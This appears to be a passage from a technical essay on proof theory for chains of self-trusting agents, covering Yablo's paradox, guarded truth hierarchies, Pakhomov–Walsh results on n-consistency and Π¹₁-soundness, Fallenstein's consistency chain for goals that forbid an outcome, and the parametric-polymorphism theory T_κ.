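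The reversed hierarchy behaves the same way if each level has its own separate T-schema axioms. A proof uses finitely many axioms, so it uses T-schema axioms only up to some level N. All the axioms in the proof hold if we keep the ordinary numbers, let every predicate above Tr_N apply to nothing, and then define Tr_N, Tr_{N−1}, and so on down to Tr_0, each applying to the true sentences that it covers. The proof therefore cannot end in a contradiction. *Further Comments on Yablo's Construction* (2025) gives the same reason why Yablo's paradox needs infinite depth. Without an endless descent, one can assign truth values to the lowest sentences and work upwards.

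Besides consistency, the argument shows that every theorem of plain arithmetic the theory proves is true, because the interpretation uses the ordinary numbers. A chain with separate axioms is therefore sound about arithmetic, but no chain in which each theory vouches for the next can be.

The drawback is that T_0 does not vouch for T_1. For every m ≥ 1, T_1 proves that Tr_m applies to "0 = 0", and PA can verify this for all m at once from the list of axioms. If T_0 vouched for T_1, it would therefore prove the general statement that Tr_m applies to "0 = 0" for every m ≥ 1. But a proof in T_0 uses axioms only up to some level N, and under the interpretation just described, Tr_{N+1} applies to nothing, which makes the general statement false. So a parent that reasons in T_0 cannot approve a child that reasons in T_1.

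### The guard and the list

The chain needs axioms that cover all levels at once to be of any use to agents, and without a guard such axioms are inconsistent. The post's remedy is the guard from the soundness chain, the condition ψ(n) that n does not code a proof of 0 = 1 in ZF. The T-schema for Tr_n then holds only if ψ(n) does. If the axioms for different levels stay separate, this changes nothing, because PA proves each instance of the guard. So the guard matters only in a schema that quantifies over levels, such as the one in a reply to the post. In slightly simplified form, T_n has the following axiom for each suitable formula φ:

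> For every m ≥ n: if ψ(m), then Tr_m applies to φ(m) if and only if φ(m).

The post uses Yablo's list to show that the guarded system cannot be sound. Take any number n and suppose Y_n. Then Tr_{n+1} does not apply to Y_{n+1}. But Y_n implies Y_{n+1}, since every number above n+1 is above n. The theory proves ψ(n+1), so it can use the T-schema for Tr_{n+1} to conclude that Tr_{n+1} does apply to Y_{n+1}, which is a contradiction. The theory therefore refutes Y_n for every n. Suppose the axioms held over the ordinary numbers. Every Y_n would be false, so by the T-schema no Tr_n would apply to Y_n. But that would make Y_0 true, which is again a contradiction. So even if the theory is consistent, it has only nonstandard models.

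The post's author added that if the system could carry out this last step itself, it would be inconsistent. With the post's guard in the quantified schema, it can. Change the list so that it skips the levels where the guard fails, and let Z_n be the sentence "for every k > n with ψ(k), Tr_k does not apply to Z_k". PA proves that ψ(k) holds for infinitely many k, since infinitely many numbers code proofs of 0 = 0. One can then argue in T_0:

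1. Take any n and suppose Z_n. Let k be the next number after n with ψ(k). Then Tr_k does not apply to Z_k.
2. Tr_j does not apply to Z_j for any j above k with ψ(j) either, because j is also above n. So Z_k holds, and by the T-schema Tr_k applies to it. This contradicts line 1, so Z_n is false.
3. Since Z_0 is false, Tr_k applies to Z_k for some k with ψ(k). By the T-schema Z_k holds, which contradicts line 2.

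The reply avoids this problem by using the cumulative guard (no number up to n codes a contradiction). The choice of guard did not matter in the soundness chain, where T_n refers only to T_{n+1}. Here it matters because a sentence that Tr_2 covers can quantify over all higher levels, and a guard that failed only at 3 would leave the infinitely many levels above 3 active.

With the cumulative guard, Hilton's consistency argument needs only a suitable model. Working in ZF (the reply uses ZFC, but this makes no difference here), suppose that ZF is inconsistent, and let b be the smallest code of a contradiction. The model is the ordinary natural numbers, where Tr_m applies to nothing when m is b or more, and Tarski's method defines Tr_{b−1}, then Tr_{b−2}, and so on down to Tr_0. The axioms hold trivially at level b and above, because the guard fails there, and they hold below b by construction.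 So T_0 is consistent if ZF is inconsistent, and the rest of the argument is as before. The general laws that a soundness proof requires also hold in this model below b, so one can add them under the same guard.

T_0 also proves a false sentence of plain arithmetic, namely that ZF is inconsistent. If ZF were consistent, every guard would hold, and the T-schema would then give, for every m at once, that Tr_m applies to Y_m if and only if Y_m. That leads to the contradiction in Yablo's list. T_0 can carry out this argument, which, unlike the derivation for the soundness chain, does not use Löb's theorem.

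### Which sentences use only higher predicates

The reply's author pointed out a gap in the sketch. When the numbers on the predicates are fixed, one can check whether a formula uses only predicates above level 5, so Tr_7 is allowed and Tr_4 is not. But the guarded schema and Yablo's sentences both quantify over the number. A formula can contain Tr_k for a variable k, with a complicated condition on k, and it may be a hard question of arithmetic whether this condition keeps k above m. The reply's author expected that a suitable definition could be found, but did not give one.

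A rule in a published version of Visser's paradox fills the gap. In the lecture slides *Syntax, Truth, Paradox*, Halbach and Rossi (2024) state a T-schema in which the number on each truth predicate must be a variable whose quantifier is restricted to levels above the one in question. A computer can check this by reading the formula. Yablo's sentences satisfy the rule because Y_n begins "for every k > n". With this rule the reply's construction works, since the truth of a sentence that Tr_m covers depends only on the predicates above Tr_m, which the construction has already fixed when it reaches Tr_m.

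Halbach and Rossi also warn that a consistency proof does not show that a theory of truth is free of paradox, because the theory may rule out the standard model. Another example they give is a 1985 theorem by the philosopher Vann McGee, in which principles for a single truth predicate, with no hierarchy, lead to ω-inconsistency.

### Kripke's standard chain

A descending chain of languages can have a standard model if no program lists its members. Several writers had assumed that Kripke's 1975 chain came from an argument about finitely many axioms at a time, like the one above for separate levels, and so had to be nonstandard. In *Ungroundedness in Tarskian Languages* (2019), Kripke replied that he had relied on Harrison orders and that his hierarchy is a standard model.

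The languages in this chain cannot all express Yablo's sentences, so his argument does not refute it. To express Y_n, the n-th language would have to describe the later languages in the chain. If a program could list the languages in order, arithmetic could describe the sequence, each language could express its own Y_n, and the contradiction would follow. So no program can list Kripke's chain in order, and, as with the sound theories along a Harrison order, no line of agents could follow it for ever.

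## How much soundness an endless chain can keep

The button argument shows that if each theory in a listable chain vouches for the next, every theory in it has a false Σ2 theorem. A designer who wants fewer false theorems can look for an endless chain in which every theory is n-consistent, so that it proves no false Σn statement, and need only prove that the next one is n-consistent too. Whether such a chain exists depends on n, and the answer changes between n = 1 and n = 2. The theories in the first three rows of the table contain PA.

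| Property that each theory has and proves of the next | Does a listable chain exist? | Can the theories be sound? |
|---|---|---|
| Consistent | Yes | Yes |
| 1-consistent | Yes | Yes |
| n-consistent, for any n from 2 upwards | No | No such chain |
| Π¹₁-sound, for theories that also speak about sets of numbers | No, and no unlistable chain exists either | No such chain |

The first row is the positive half of Friedman, Smoryński and Solovay's answer to Gaifman. Suppose that each T_n is PA plus the sentence "T_{n+1} is consistent", and that T_0 is consistent. The added sentence is Π1, and a consistent theory proves only true Π1 statements, so T_1 is consistent. The same argument then shows that T_2 is consistent, and so on. Every added sentence is therefore true, and every theory in the chain is sound. Fallenstein's chain is an explicit example.

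### A chain of 1-consistent theories

Pakhomov and Walsh built a listable chain for the second row out of false sentences. Their base theory is EA, the weak fragment of arithmetic. Let E_0 be EA, and let E_{k+1} be EA plus the sentence "E_k is 1-consistent". Let IΣ2 be PA with induction only for Σ2 formulas. The theory T_n is EA plus the sentence

> Some number p codes a proof in IΣ2 of a false Σ1 sentence, and E_{p−n} is 1-consistent.

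(When n is larger than p, p − n counts as 0.) T_n proves that T_{n+1} is 1-consistent as follows:

1. The number p is larger than n. IΣ2 is sound, so every Σ1 sentence that it proves with a code up to n is true, and EA can verify each of these sentences by calculation.
2. Since p − n is above 0, E_{p−n} is EA plus "E_{p−n−1} is 1-consistent". By the axiom of T_n, this theory is 1-consistent.
3. A 1-consistent theory remains 1-consistent when one adds a true Π1 sentence. "The proof p ends in a false Σ1 sentence" is such a sentence, so one can add it to E_{p−n}.
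4. The resulting theory proves the axiom of T_{n+1}, so T_{n+1} is 1-consistent.

T_n is itself 1-consistent, because its axiom is provable in a 1-consistent theory, IΣ2 + "IΣ2 is not 1-consistent". That theory is 1-consistent by the same version of Gödel's second theorem that makes PA + "PA is not 1-consistent" 1-consistent. IΣ2 proves that every E_k is 1-consistent, so the larger theory proves the axiom of T_n for every n. It therefore proves every Σ1 statement that T_n proves, and since it proves no false ones, neither does T_n.

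The added axioms are false, because IΣ2 proves no false Σ1 sentence, but they are false only at the Σ2 level. In any model of T_0, p is larger than every ordinary number, and the chain is a finite tower of height p, much like the guarded chain with its contradiction in ZF.

Łełyk and Walsh later modified Visser's construction to avoid false axioms. In a slightly simplified version, with ZF in place of their weaker theory, a program lists T_n by printing the axioms of PA and then going through all ZF proofs with codes up to n. Whenever one proves a Σ1 sentence, "there is an x such that ...", the program searches for such an x. When all these searches have succeeded, it prints the sentence "T_{n+1} is 1-consistent". If one of the Σ1 sentences were false, the search for its x would never end, and T_n would just be PA.

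If ZF is 1-consistent, every search succeeds. T_0 is then 1-consistent, and the proof is Hilton's argument moved up one level:

1. Work in ZF and suppose that ZF proves a false Σ1 sentence. Let b be the smallest code of such a proof. Then T_b is PA, and the theories from T_b back to T_0 form a finite tower over PA whose added axioms are all true. So T_0 is sound.
2. Therefore ZF proves "if T_0 is not 1-consistent, then ZF is 1-consistent".
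3. Suppose that T_0 is in fact not 1-consistent, so that it refutes some true Π1 sentence π. The theory ZF + π can verify this refutation. By step 2 it proves that ZF is 1-consistent, and hence that ZF + π is consistent.
4. By Gödel's second theorem, ZF + π is inconsistent. So ZF refutes a true Π1 sentence, which means that ZF is not 1-consistent.

The sentence "T_{n+1} is 1-consistent" is Π2, and every Π2 sentence that a 1-consistent theory proves is true. So all the added sentences are true, and the whole chain is sound.

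The program could also print the full soundness schema of T_{n+1} instead of the single sentence. The four steps still hold, except that T_0 in step 1 is now PA+b. This gives a listable chain in which each theory vouches for the next without restriction and no theory proves a false Σ1 statement. The guarded theories prove that ZF is inconsistent, but the theories in this chain prove only that ZF has a false Σ1 theorem, which is a false Σ2 statement.

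The improvement makes some of the proofs much longer. The guard was easy to check, but here n may code a ZF proof that a certain program halts, and the only general way to confirm this in PA is to run the program until it stops. By an argument like the one for the program D on the ascending tower, the lengths of these runs eventually outgrow every function that ZF can prove to be defined for all inputs. Agents in the button story who search for proofs only up to a reasonable limit may therefore fail to find them, and then they press the button. These long proofs appear only far along the chain, though, because a number has to be enormous to code a ZF proof of anything interesting.

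### Why 2-consistency is out of reach

Pakhomov and Walsh proved that no listable chain exists at the next level. Their proof, given here with PA as the base theory, assumes that such a chain exists and removes its first member. Call a chain good if

- some program lists it and all its theories contain PA,
- T_0 is 2-consistent, and
- every T_n proves that T_{n+1} is 2-consistent.

Let DS₂ be the sentence "there is a good chain". The following argument takes place in PA + DS₂.

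1. Take a good chain T_0, T_1, T_2, ... and drop T_0. A program that runs the old one on n+1 whenever it receives n lists the rest.
2. Let C be the sentence "every theory in the shortened list contains PA and proves that the next is 2-consistent". C is true. It is also a Π2 statement, because it says that for every position in the list, and every axiom of PA, there are certain proofs.
3. A 2-consistent theory is consistent with every true Π2 statement. So T_0 + C is consistent.
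4. T_0 proves that T_1 is 2-consistent. With C, this means that the shortened list is a good chain. So T_0 + C proves DS₂.
5. T_0 + C contains PA, so it proves everything that PA + DS₂ proves. Since T_0 + C is consistent, so is PA + DS₂.

PA + DS₂ proves its own consistency, so by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem it is inconsistent. PA therefore refutes DS₂, and since PA is sound, no good chain exists.

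The third step depends on the level. If T_0 were only 1-consistent, it would be consistent with every true Π1 statement, but C is Π2. The corresponding proof for plain consistency cannot rely on T_0 being consistent with C either, so it also assumes that the base theory proves the descent, which lets T_0 prove C outright. At level 2 this assumption is unnecessary, and the theorem covers every listable chain, including those whose descent PA cannot prove.

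The false Σ2 sentence from the button argument belongs to the same level, and the argument gives a second proof of the theorem. Agent n infers φ(n+2) from "T_{n+1} proves φ(n+2)". Since φ(n+2) is a Σ2 sentence, T_n needs to prove only that T_{n+1} is 2-consistent, not the whole soundness schema. So in any listable chain where each theory proves that the next is 2-consistent, every T_n proves the false sentence φ(n+1), and none of them is 2-consistent.

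Pakhomov and Walsh state the theorem with EA as the base theory, but they use a specially adapted definition of proof. Walsh explains in the survey of natural theories that with the ordinary definition, the argument works over BΣ1 but not over EA. When a program lists the axioms, the statement that a text is a proof includes the claim that each axiom in it eventually appears in the list. EA is too weak to combine these claims into a single Σ1 statement.

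The idea of dropping the first member comes from computability theory. The jump of a set X of numbers is the halting problem for programs that can consult X, and it is always harder to compute than X. John Steel proved that there is no endless sequence of sets in which each set can compute the jump of the next and a single arithmetical condition singles out each set from the one before. Friedman found another proof that uses Gödel's second theorem, and Pakhomov and Walsh adapted it to theories. *Incompleteness and Jump Hierarchies* (2019) describes a version of the method in which the theory proves its own consistency by building a model that contains a tail of the descending sequence.

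### Theories that speak about sets

The theorem for 2-consistency does not rule out chains that no program can list. There are even endless sequences of sound theories along a Harrison order in which each theory vouches for the next. A stronger notion of soundness rules out these sequences too.

Second-order arithmetic has variables for both numbers and sets of numbers. In its standard weak system, ACA₀, every formula of ordinary arithmetic defines a set. ACA₀ proves the same statements about numbers as PA. A Π¹₁ statement has the form "for every set X, ...", where the rest quantifies only over numbers. An important example is "this order has no endless descent", since a set can code an endless descent. A theory is Π¹₁-sound when all its Π¹₁ theorems are true. Equivalently, it is consistent with every true Σ¹₁ statement, which has the form "there is a set X such that ...".

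Pakhomov and Walsh show that there is no endless sequence, however complicated, of Π¹₁-sound, listable theories extending ACA₀ in which each proves the Π¹₁-soundness of the next. A set of numbers can code any sequence of theories, so the claim "there is a sequence that starts with T_1 and in which each theory proves the Π¹₁-soundness of the next" is a Σ¹₁ statement. If T_0, T_1, T_2, ... is such a sequence, the claim is true, and T_0 is consistent with it because T_0 is Π¹₁-sound. The rest of the proof is the same as for 2-consistency, and ACA₀ can carry it out.

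If a tower of theories is built over ACA₀ along the Harrison order, and each theory proves the Π¹₁-soundness of the theories below it, then each theory also proves that no endless descent starts from any lower point. But the Harrison order has endless descents, and whenever one starts from a point, another starts from some lower point. The theory at the upper point therefore proves a false statement. The soundness schema of ordinary arithmetic does not cause this conflict, because its formulas do not mention arbitrary sets.

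Since every descent in this ordering ends, each Π¹₁-sound theory has an ordinal rank, which Pakhomov and Walsh call its reflection rank. ACA₀ has rank 0, and adding Π¹₁-soundness α times gives a theory of rank α. Pakhomov and Walsh prove that reflection rank equals the proof-theoretic ordinal for all Π¹₁-sound extensions of a somewhat stronger base theory. If an agent required Π¹₁-soundness of its successors, every line of its descendants would therefore end, as on the ascending tower.

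Pakhomov and Walsh offer the theorem as a partial explanation of why natural theories seem to be ordered by strength with no endless descents. When mathematicians show that one theory proves another's consistency, they can often show that it also proves the other's Π¹₁-soundness, and the relation of proving Π¹₁-soundness has no endless descents among the theories in question.

*An incompleteness theorem via ordinal analysis* (Walsh, 2021) gives a later proof that compares the theories' proof-theoretic ordinals instead of using Gödel's theorem. If T_n proves that T_{n+1} is Π¹₁-sound, it can combine all the orders that T_{n+1} proves well-founded (free of infinite descent) into one long order and prove that this order is well-founded too. The ordinal of T_n is therefore larger than that of T_{n+1}, so an endless chain of theories would give an infinite descending sequence of ordinals, which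 cannot exist. The proof also covers some theories whose axioms no program can list, provided that a Σ¹₁ formula defines the axioms and the theories contain a slightly stronger base system.

### When the description is not a program

If a program no longer has to be able to list a theory's axioms, whether the theory proves its own consistency can depend on how the axioms are described. One description of PA's axioms is "x is an axiom of PA, and PA is consistent". Since PA is consistent, this describes exactly the axioms of PA. PA can prove that the theory described this way is consistent by considering two cases. If PA is consistent, the description gives PA, which is consistent by assumption. If PA is inconsistent, the description gives no axioms, and pure logic is consistent. So under this description PA proves its own consistency, and PA, PA, PA, ... is an endless chain. Gödel's second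 theorem does not apply, because it requires a description from which a computer could list the axioms, and no computer could use this one without first settling whether PA is consistent.

Towsner and Walsh (2025) use the same trick in second-order arithmetic in *A classification of incompleteness statements*. They ask when a theory can prove its own Π¹₁- or Σ¹₁-soundness, if its axioms have a Π¹₁ or Σ¹₁ description and it is in fact Π¹₁- or Σ¹₁-sound. In six of the eight combinations, some theory can prove its own soundness. In the other two, none can: no Π¹₁-sound theory with a Σ¹₁ description proves its own Π¹₁-soundness, and the same holds with Π¹₁ and Σ¹₁ swapped.

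For chains of 2-consistent theories, Antonio Montalbán and Volodya Shavrukov independently asked whether the ban on listable chains extends to sequences that a computer could produce with an oracle for the halting problem. Such sequences are also called limit-computable, because an ordinary program can produce them by guessing each member and revising the guess finitely many times, without ever indicating which guess is final. Łełyk and Walsh found that the answer depends on how one encodes the sequence in arithmetic.

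A suitable chain exists in what they call the slice encoding, where a single formula expresses "φ is an axiom of T_n". Its construction follows the program for 1-consistency, but with Σ2 sentences. The axioms of T_n are those of PA and, if every Σ2 sentence with a ZF proof coded by a number up to n is true, the sentence "T_{n+1} is 2-consistent". No program can check this condition, because no finite calculation can confirm even a correct x in "there is an x such that for all y ...". A Σ2 formula can express the condition, however, and the earlier consistency argument works one level up. Łełyk and Walsh bring the formula down to Π1 form by repeating the added sentence many times within one long axiom. The length of the axiom then limits the search for each x, and an oracle for the halting problem can check each candidate.

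The index encoding gives the opposite answer. In this encoding, a formula expresses the relation "program e lists the axioms of T_n". Each T_n must prove that some program satisfies the formula for position n+1, and that any program satisfying it lists a 2-consistent theory. Łełyk and Walsh show that no Σ2 formula meets these conditions. Since every limit-computable sequence of programs has a Σ2 description, the ban does extend to these sequences. It does not extend to Π2 formulas, because one of them does work.

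The difference comes from the sentence C in the proof about listable chains. With a Σ2 formula for the programs, "every program for position n proves that the next theory is 2-consistent" is still Π2, so a 2-consistent T_0 is consistent with it. With a Π1 formula for the axioms, T_n proves a statement if there are axioms, each satisfying a Π1 condition, from which the statement follows. This makes C a Π3 statement, and a 2-consistent theory can refute a true Π3 statement.

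A machine that builds a successor has to install a particular proof checker, which runs a particular program for its axioms. The machine therefore needs an index, and it has no oracle for the halting problem. Even if a limit-computable rule existed, it would not help, because the machine could never verify that its current guess about the successor's axioms was final.

If the machine used the chain in the slice encoding, a parent could print its child's axioms correctly, but at infinitely many places along the chain it would have no proof that the child's program lists a 2-consistent theory. If ZF is 2-consistent, every proviso in that chain is true, so T_{n+1} is PA plus the sentence "T_{n+2} is 2-consistent", and a short program can print these axioms for every n. But T_n proves the 2-consistency of whatever theory satisfies the formula, so to trust the program in its child, the parent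 would also have to prove that the program's output satisfies the formula, which means proving that the proviso holds at n+1. If T_n could do this for every n from some point on, the printed theories from there on would form a listable chain of 2-consistent theories, each proving the 2-consistency of the next, and no such chain exists.

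## A sound chain for goals that forbid an outcome

A line of machines can go on for ever with sound theories if its goal only forbids an outcome, because each theory then has to prove no more than that the next one is consistent. Paul Christiano and Benja Fallenstein worked out such a chain at MIRI's workshop in December 2013, and Fallenstein wrote it up. The chain keeps the guard of Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's chain and changes what the guard protects. With ψ(n) again standing for "n does not code a proof of 0 = 1 in ZF", T_n is PA plus a single axiom:

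> If ψ(n), then T_{n+1} is consistent.

If ZF is consistent, PA proves each ψ(n) by calculation, so each T_n proves that T_{n+1} is consistent. (Fallenstein's guard refers to ZFC, but this makes no difference because PA proves that ZFC is consistent if ZF is.)

### Why every theory is sound

The consistency proof is Hilton's argument again, with a simpler tower. Suppose, working in ZF, that b is the smallest code of a contradiction in ZF. T_b then has the same theorems as PA, and the earlier theories form a finite tower:

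- T_{b−1} is PA + "PA is consistent".
- T_{b−2} is PA + "T_{b−1} is consistent".
- The pattern continues up to T_0, which is b steps above PA.

Each added sentence is true, and ZF can prove this, so ZF proves that if ZF is inconsistent, then T_0 is consistent. As in the soundness chain, it follows that if ZF is consistent, then T_0 is too, and therefore so are all the later theories.

Each T_n is also sound. The axiom it adds to PA is that T_{n+1} is consistent if ψ(n) holds. This axiom is true because T_{n+1} is consistent, and a theory with only true axioms has only true theorems.

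The same step would fail for Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's chain. Their axioms for T_n are true only if T_{n+1} proves nothing false, which depends on whether the axioms of T_{n+1} are true, and so on without end. In the new chain, the truth of an axiom depends only on the consistency of the next theory, and the finite-tower argument shows that every theory in the chain is consistent.

ZF can prove that every theory in the chain is sound, but it cannot prove that the chain never ends. If b existed, T_b would have the same theorems as PA and would not prove T_{b+1} consistent, so proving that the chain never ends would also prove that ZF is consistent. With Fallenstein's other guard, "n does not code a proof of 0 = 1 in T_0", we can prove that the chain never ends from a much weaker assumption, that PA is 1-consistent. Under that guard, if T_0 were inconsistent, it would be PA plus a finite tower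 of consistency statements. A 1-consistent theory stays consistent when one adds a true Π1 sentence. "PA is consistent" is such a sentence, so PA + "PA is consistent" is consistent. The consistency of that theory is also a true Π1 sentence, and by induction every finite tower is consistent. So T_0 is consistent, the guard always holds, and the chain is endless and sound.

### Trusting a successor about what never happens

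A consistent theory that contains basic arithmetic proves only true Π1 statements, because it would refute any false one by a finite calculation. T_n can carry out this argument about T_{n+1}, since it proves that T_{n+1} is consistent and contains PA. So for every Π1 formula φ(x), T_n proves that φ(x) holds for every x for which T_{n+1} proves it, including cases where nobody has found the proof yet.

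Even the weak theory EA can carry out this reasoning, as Pakhomov and Walsh recall. Łełyk and Walsh state the conclusion as a single formula. They can do this because arithmetic can define truth for Π1 statements, which are true if the search for a counterexample never succeeds.

Suppose now that the goal is that no machine ever pulls a certain lever. Whether a machine pulls it at time t must be a checkable fact, as it is if a computer can simulate the machines and their surroundings up to time t. The goal is then a Π1 statement. The child can run one of many control programs or stay switched off. It runs a program p only if, within a fixed search limit, it finds a proof in T_{n+1} of the sentence "if the child runs p, then no machine ever pulls the lever". The parent reasons in T_n:

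1. For every p, if the child runs p, then T_{n+1} proves "if the child runs p, then no machine ever pulls the lever".
2. That sentence is Π1, and T_{n+1} is consistent, so if T_{n+1} proves the sentence, it is true.
3. So if the child runs p, no machine ever pulls the lever.
4. If the child stays off, no machine ever pulls the lever either.
5. So building the child is safe.

The first line comes from the child's source code, and the fourth from what the parent can prove directly about the lever. The second line requires "the child runs p" to be checkable, a condition that Fallenstein's note states for actions in general. The sentence then means that at every time t, either the child does not run p or no machine pulls the lever, and a computer can check this for each t.

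The argument could fail if the action were described differently. For example, the sentence "if the child never cuts the power, then no machine ever pulls the lever" is not Π1 in form. Seeing a machine pull the lever on Tuesday would not refute it, since the child might still cut the power on Wednesday. The consistency of T_{n+1} therefore does not guarantee that the sentence is true. The problem does not arise if the designer describes each action as running a particular program, because the program is a finite text even if it runs for ever.

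If a child builds a grandchild that reasons in T_{n+2}, the child can approve it by the same argument with n+1 in place of n. The parent does not have to prove anything about T_{n+2}, because it relies on the child's conclusion about the lever, which covers whatever the grandchild does.

Fallenstein and Soares's agent, which compares the expected utility of an action with that of its fallback, can often use this chain too. If a computer can approximate both expected utilities to any required precision, then "the action's expected utility is at least as large as the fallback's" is a Π1 statement, because if it were false, a close enough approximation would show that.

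### Where the proof of unsoundness breaks

The proof that Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's theories T_n are unsound adds the sentence G, "for every n, ψ(n)", to each theory and shows that T_n + G proves the consistency of T_{n+1} + G. This requires T_n to prove that if T_{n+1} proves G false, then G is false.

In the consistency chain, T_n cannot make this inference. "G is false" means that some number codes a contradiction in ZF. This is a Σ1 statement, and a consistent theory can prove false Σ1 statements, so the consistency of T_{n+1} does not settle whether T_{n+1} + G is consistent.

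Adding G makes all the theories in the chain equivalent. PA can formalize the consistency proof, so PA proves that if ZF is consistent, then so is every T_n. PA + G therefore proves the axiom of every T_n, and every T_n + G has the same theorems as PA + "ZF is consistent". If T_n + G proved the consistency of T_{n+1} + G, then PA + G would prove its own consistency. But if ZF is consistent, PA + G is sound and therefore consistent, so by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem it cannot prove its own consistency.

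Each T_n leaves G undecided. It cannot refute G, because it is sound and G is true. It cannot prove G either, because ZF proves every theorem of T_n and would then prove its own consistency. So an agent using this chain can prove neither that the search for a contradiction in ZF will end nor that it will run forever.

### Goals that the chain does not license

Suppose instead that the goal is for some machine to press a button at some time. The child has a proof in T_{n+1} that running p will achieve this, but T_n proves only that T_{n+1} is consistent. The parent therefore can't rule out that T_{n+1} has false theorems of this form.

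No argument in T_n can fill the gap, because T_n does not even prove that PA is 1-consistent. Let π be the true Π1 sentence that T_n adds to PA as an axiom. If PA + π proved that PA is 1-consistent, it would prove that PA is consistent with every true Π1 sentence, including π. It would therefore prove its own consistency, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out. Łełyk and Walsh cite a general version of this fact, in which the added sentences may be more complicated. Since T_{n+1} contains PA, T_n does not prove that T_{n+1} is 1-consistent either. Goodstein's theorem is equivalent to the 1-consistency of PA, so no agent on this chain can prove that all Goodstein sequences end, whereas every agent on Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's chain can.

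The table applies this to several goals, assuming that a computer can check what happens at any given time.

| Goal | Form | Does the chain license it? |
|---|---|---|
| No machine ever pulls the lever. | Π1 | Yes |
| Some machine presses the button at some time. | Σ1 | No |
| Some machine presses the button before noon tomorrow. | Checkable fact | Yes |
| Every alarm gets an answer sooner or later. | Π2 | No |
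| Every alarm gets an answer within ten minutes. | Π1 | Yes |
| No machine ever pulls the lever, and some machine presses the button at some time. | Π1 and Σ1 together | Only the part about the lever |

A machine could meet the goal about the lever by staying switched off, so designers who want useful work have to add tasks. The chain can handle tasks with deadlines, because a missed deadline can be detected at a definite time, and a theory that had proved the deadline would be met would then be inconsistent. For the last goal in the table, the parent can also press the button itself before it builds the child, so it needs to trust the child only about the lever. This does not work for the alarms, since no single machine can answer all of them before handing over.

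Not every sound chain has this restriction. The listable chain of sound theories in which each theory proves the next 1-consistent allows all the goals in the table, though some of its agents need far longer proofs.

### What the descendants can still prove

T_n proves everything that T_{n+1} proves, because the only axiom that T_{n+1} adds to PA is a Π1 sentence that T_n can prove. The theories therefore all have the same proof-theoretic ordinal from some point on, by the argument given for the guarded chain. Fallenstein conjectured, without checking, that every theory in the chain has the ordinal ε0, like PA.

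The conjecture is true if we define a theory's ordinal as the first one, in the standard notation, along which the theory does not prove transfinite induction for all formulas of arithmetic. T_n contains PA, so it proves induction along every ordinal below ε0. If T_n also proved induction along ε0, then by the result of Kreisel and Lévy it would prove the soundness schema for PA, and hence the 1-consistency of PA, which it does not prove. So every theory in the chain has the ordinal ε0.

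Another common definition of a theory's ordinal uses the lengths of the computable orders that the theory proves to have no endless descent. This definition requires ACA₀ in place of PA, since the property concerns sets. *A characterization of ordinal analysis* (Walsh 2021) states a theorem, commonly attributed to Kreisel, that adding a true Σ¹₁ sentence to a listable, Π¹₁-sound extension of ACA₀ leaves this ordinal unchanged. A sentence about numbers alone counts as Σ¹₁, so adding the axiom of T_n does not change the ordinal, and the conjecture holds under this definition too. However, this is weaker evidence than it looks, because the theorem applies to every true sentence of arithmetic, and even adding the soundness schema for PA to ACA₀ would not raise the ordinal.

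By contrast, the conjecture fails on a third measure, which counts how many times one must add a consistency statement, starting from EA, to obtain all the Π1 theorems of a theory. Joosten (2012), in *Π^0_1-ordinal analysis beyond first-order arithmetic*, records that PA has the ordinal ε0 on this measure and PA + "PA is consistent" has ε0·2, although the two have the same ordinal on the coarser measures. Every T_n proves that PA is consistent, so each has an ordinal of at least ε0·2. Fallenstein's argument that the ordinals stop falling still applies, provided that this measure assigns ordinals to the theories at all. Far enough along the chain, T_n and T_{n+1} then have the same ordinal, even though T_n proves that T_{n+1} is consistent.

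When agents have to decide which programs to run, the constant ordinal ε0 means that every later agent can compute any function the first agent can prove computable on all inputs, using a program the later agent can prove to halt. To see why, suppose that T_n proves that a program p halts on every input. Let q be a program that runs p while searching for a counterexample to the axiom π, and stops as soon as either finishes. PA proves that q always halts, because p halts if π is true and the search succeeds if π is false. Since π is in fact true, the search never succeeds, and q gives the same results as p. On the ascending tower, by contrast, each step down loses functions that grow faster than any the weaker theory can prove computable on all inputs.

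A designer has a reason to use T_1, even though T_0 proves everything that T_1 proves and more, because an agent that reasons in T_0 can approve a child that reasons in T_1 but not one that reasons in T_0. T_0 is itself weaker than T_0 + "T_0 is consistent", and rejecting a theory because a stronger one exists would rule out every sound theory, including PA.

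## One theory with an unspecified number of steps left

In every chain so far, each generation of agents reasons in a different theory from its parents. Fallenstein found a way for all generations to use the same one. Its language contains a constant κ (kappa), which stands for some natural number, but the axioms don't fix its value. A parent may trust its child's proofs only after lowering κ by one. If κ had a known value, this trust would run out after that many generations. Because the value is left unspecified, a child can reason about its own successor exactly as its parent reasoned about it.

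Yudkowsky and Herreshoff call the method parametric polymorphism in their draft. Programmers use this term for code that works the same way on every type of data, and here a proof has to work the same way for every value of κ.

### The axioms

With PA as the base, the theory T_κ consists of the axioms of PA, in which formulas may now contain κ, and the following axiom for each formula φ(x):

> If κ > 0, then for all x: if T_κ proves φ(x), then φ(x) holds with κ−1 in place of κ.

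The definition refers to itself, which Gödel's method allows, as it did for the chains. Suppose that T_κ proves "the machine runs safely for κ + 5 steps". If κ is above 0, the axiom replaces κ with κ − 1 and gives "the machine runs safely for κ + 4 steps". If T_κ proves a statement φ that does not contain κ, the replacement changes nothing, and the axiom gives φ itself, provided κ is above 0.

The replacement leaves the provability part, "T_κ proves φ(x)", unchanged. The formula φ appears there only as a code number, so any κ in φ is just a symbol in a text and does not refer to anything. Whether a text is a proof in T_κ does not depend on which number κ names.

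### Why the axioms are true for every κ

The theory T_κ is true of the ordinary natural numbers whichever number κ names. The proof is by induction on that number.

If κ names 0, the axioms that T_κ adds to PA hold trivially, because each begins "if κ > 0". Suppose all the axioms are true when κ names n, and let κ name n+1.

1. Take any formula φ and any number c such that T_κ proves φ(c).
2. The axioms are true when κ names n, and logic leads only from truths to truths. So φ(c) is true when κ names n.
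3. When κ names n+1, the expression κ−1 names n. So φ(c) with κ−1 in place of κ is true when κ names n+1.

The axiom for φ is therefore true, so all the axioms are true when κ names n+1. The proof assumes only that PA is true. It also shows that any statement T_κ proves about κ holds for every number. T_κ therefore doesn't prove that κ is above 0 or that κ is 0, and it sets no upper limit on κ.

The theories in the guarded chain prove that their guard fails somewhere, but T_κ neither proves nor refutes its own condition, κ > 0. The agents' rule of action therefore has to work whether or not κ > 0.

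### How much arithmetic the theory contains

If T_κ proves a statement that does not mention κ, then PA proves it too. Replacing κ with 0 throughout the T_κ proof, except inside code numbers, gives a proof in PA. The axioms of PA remain axioms of PA, and the other axioms now begin "if 0 > 0", so PA proves them.

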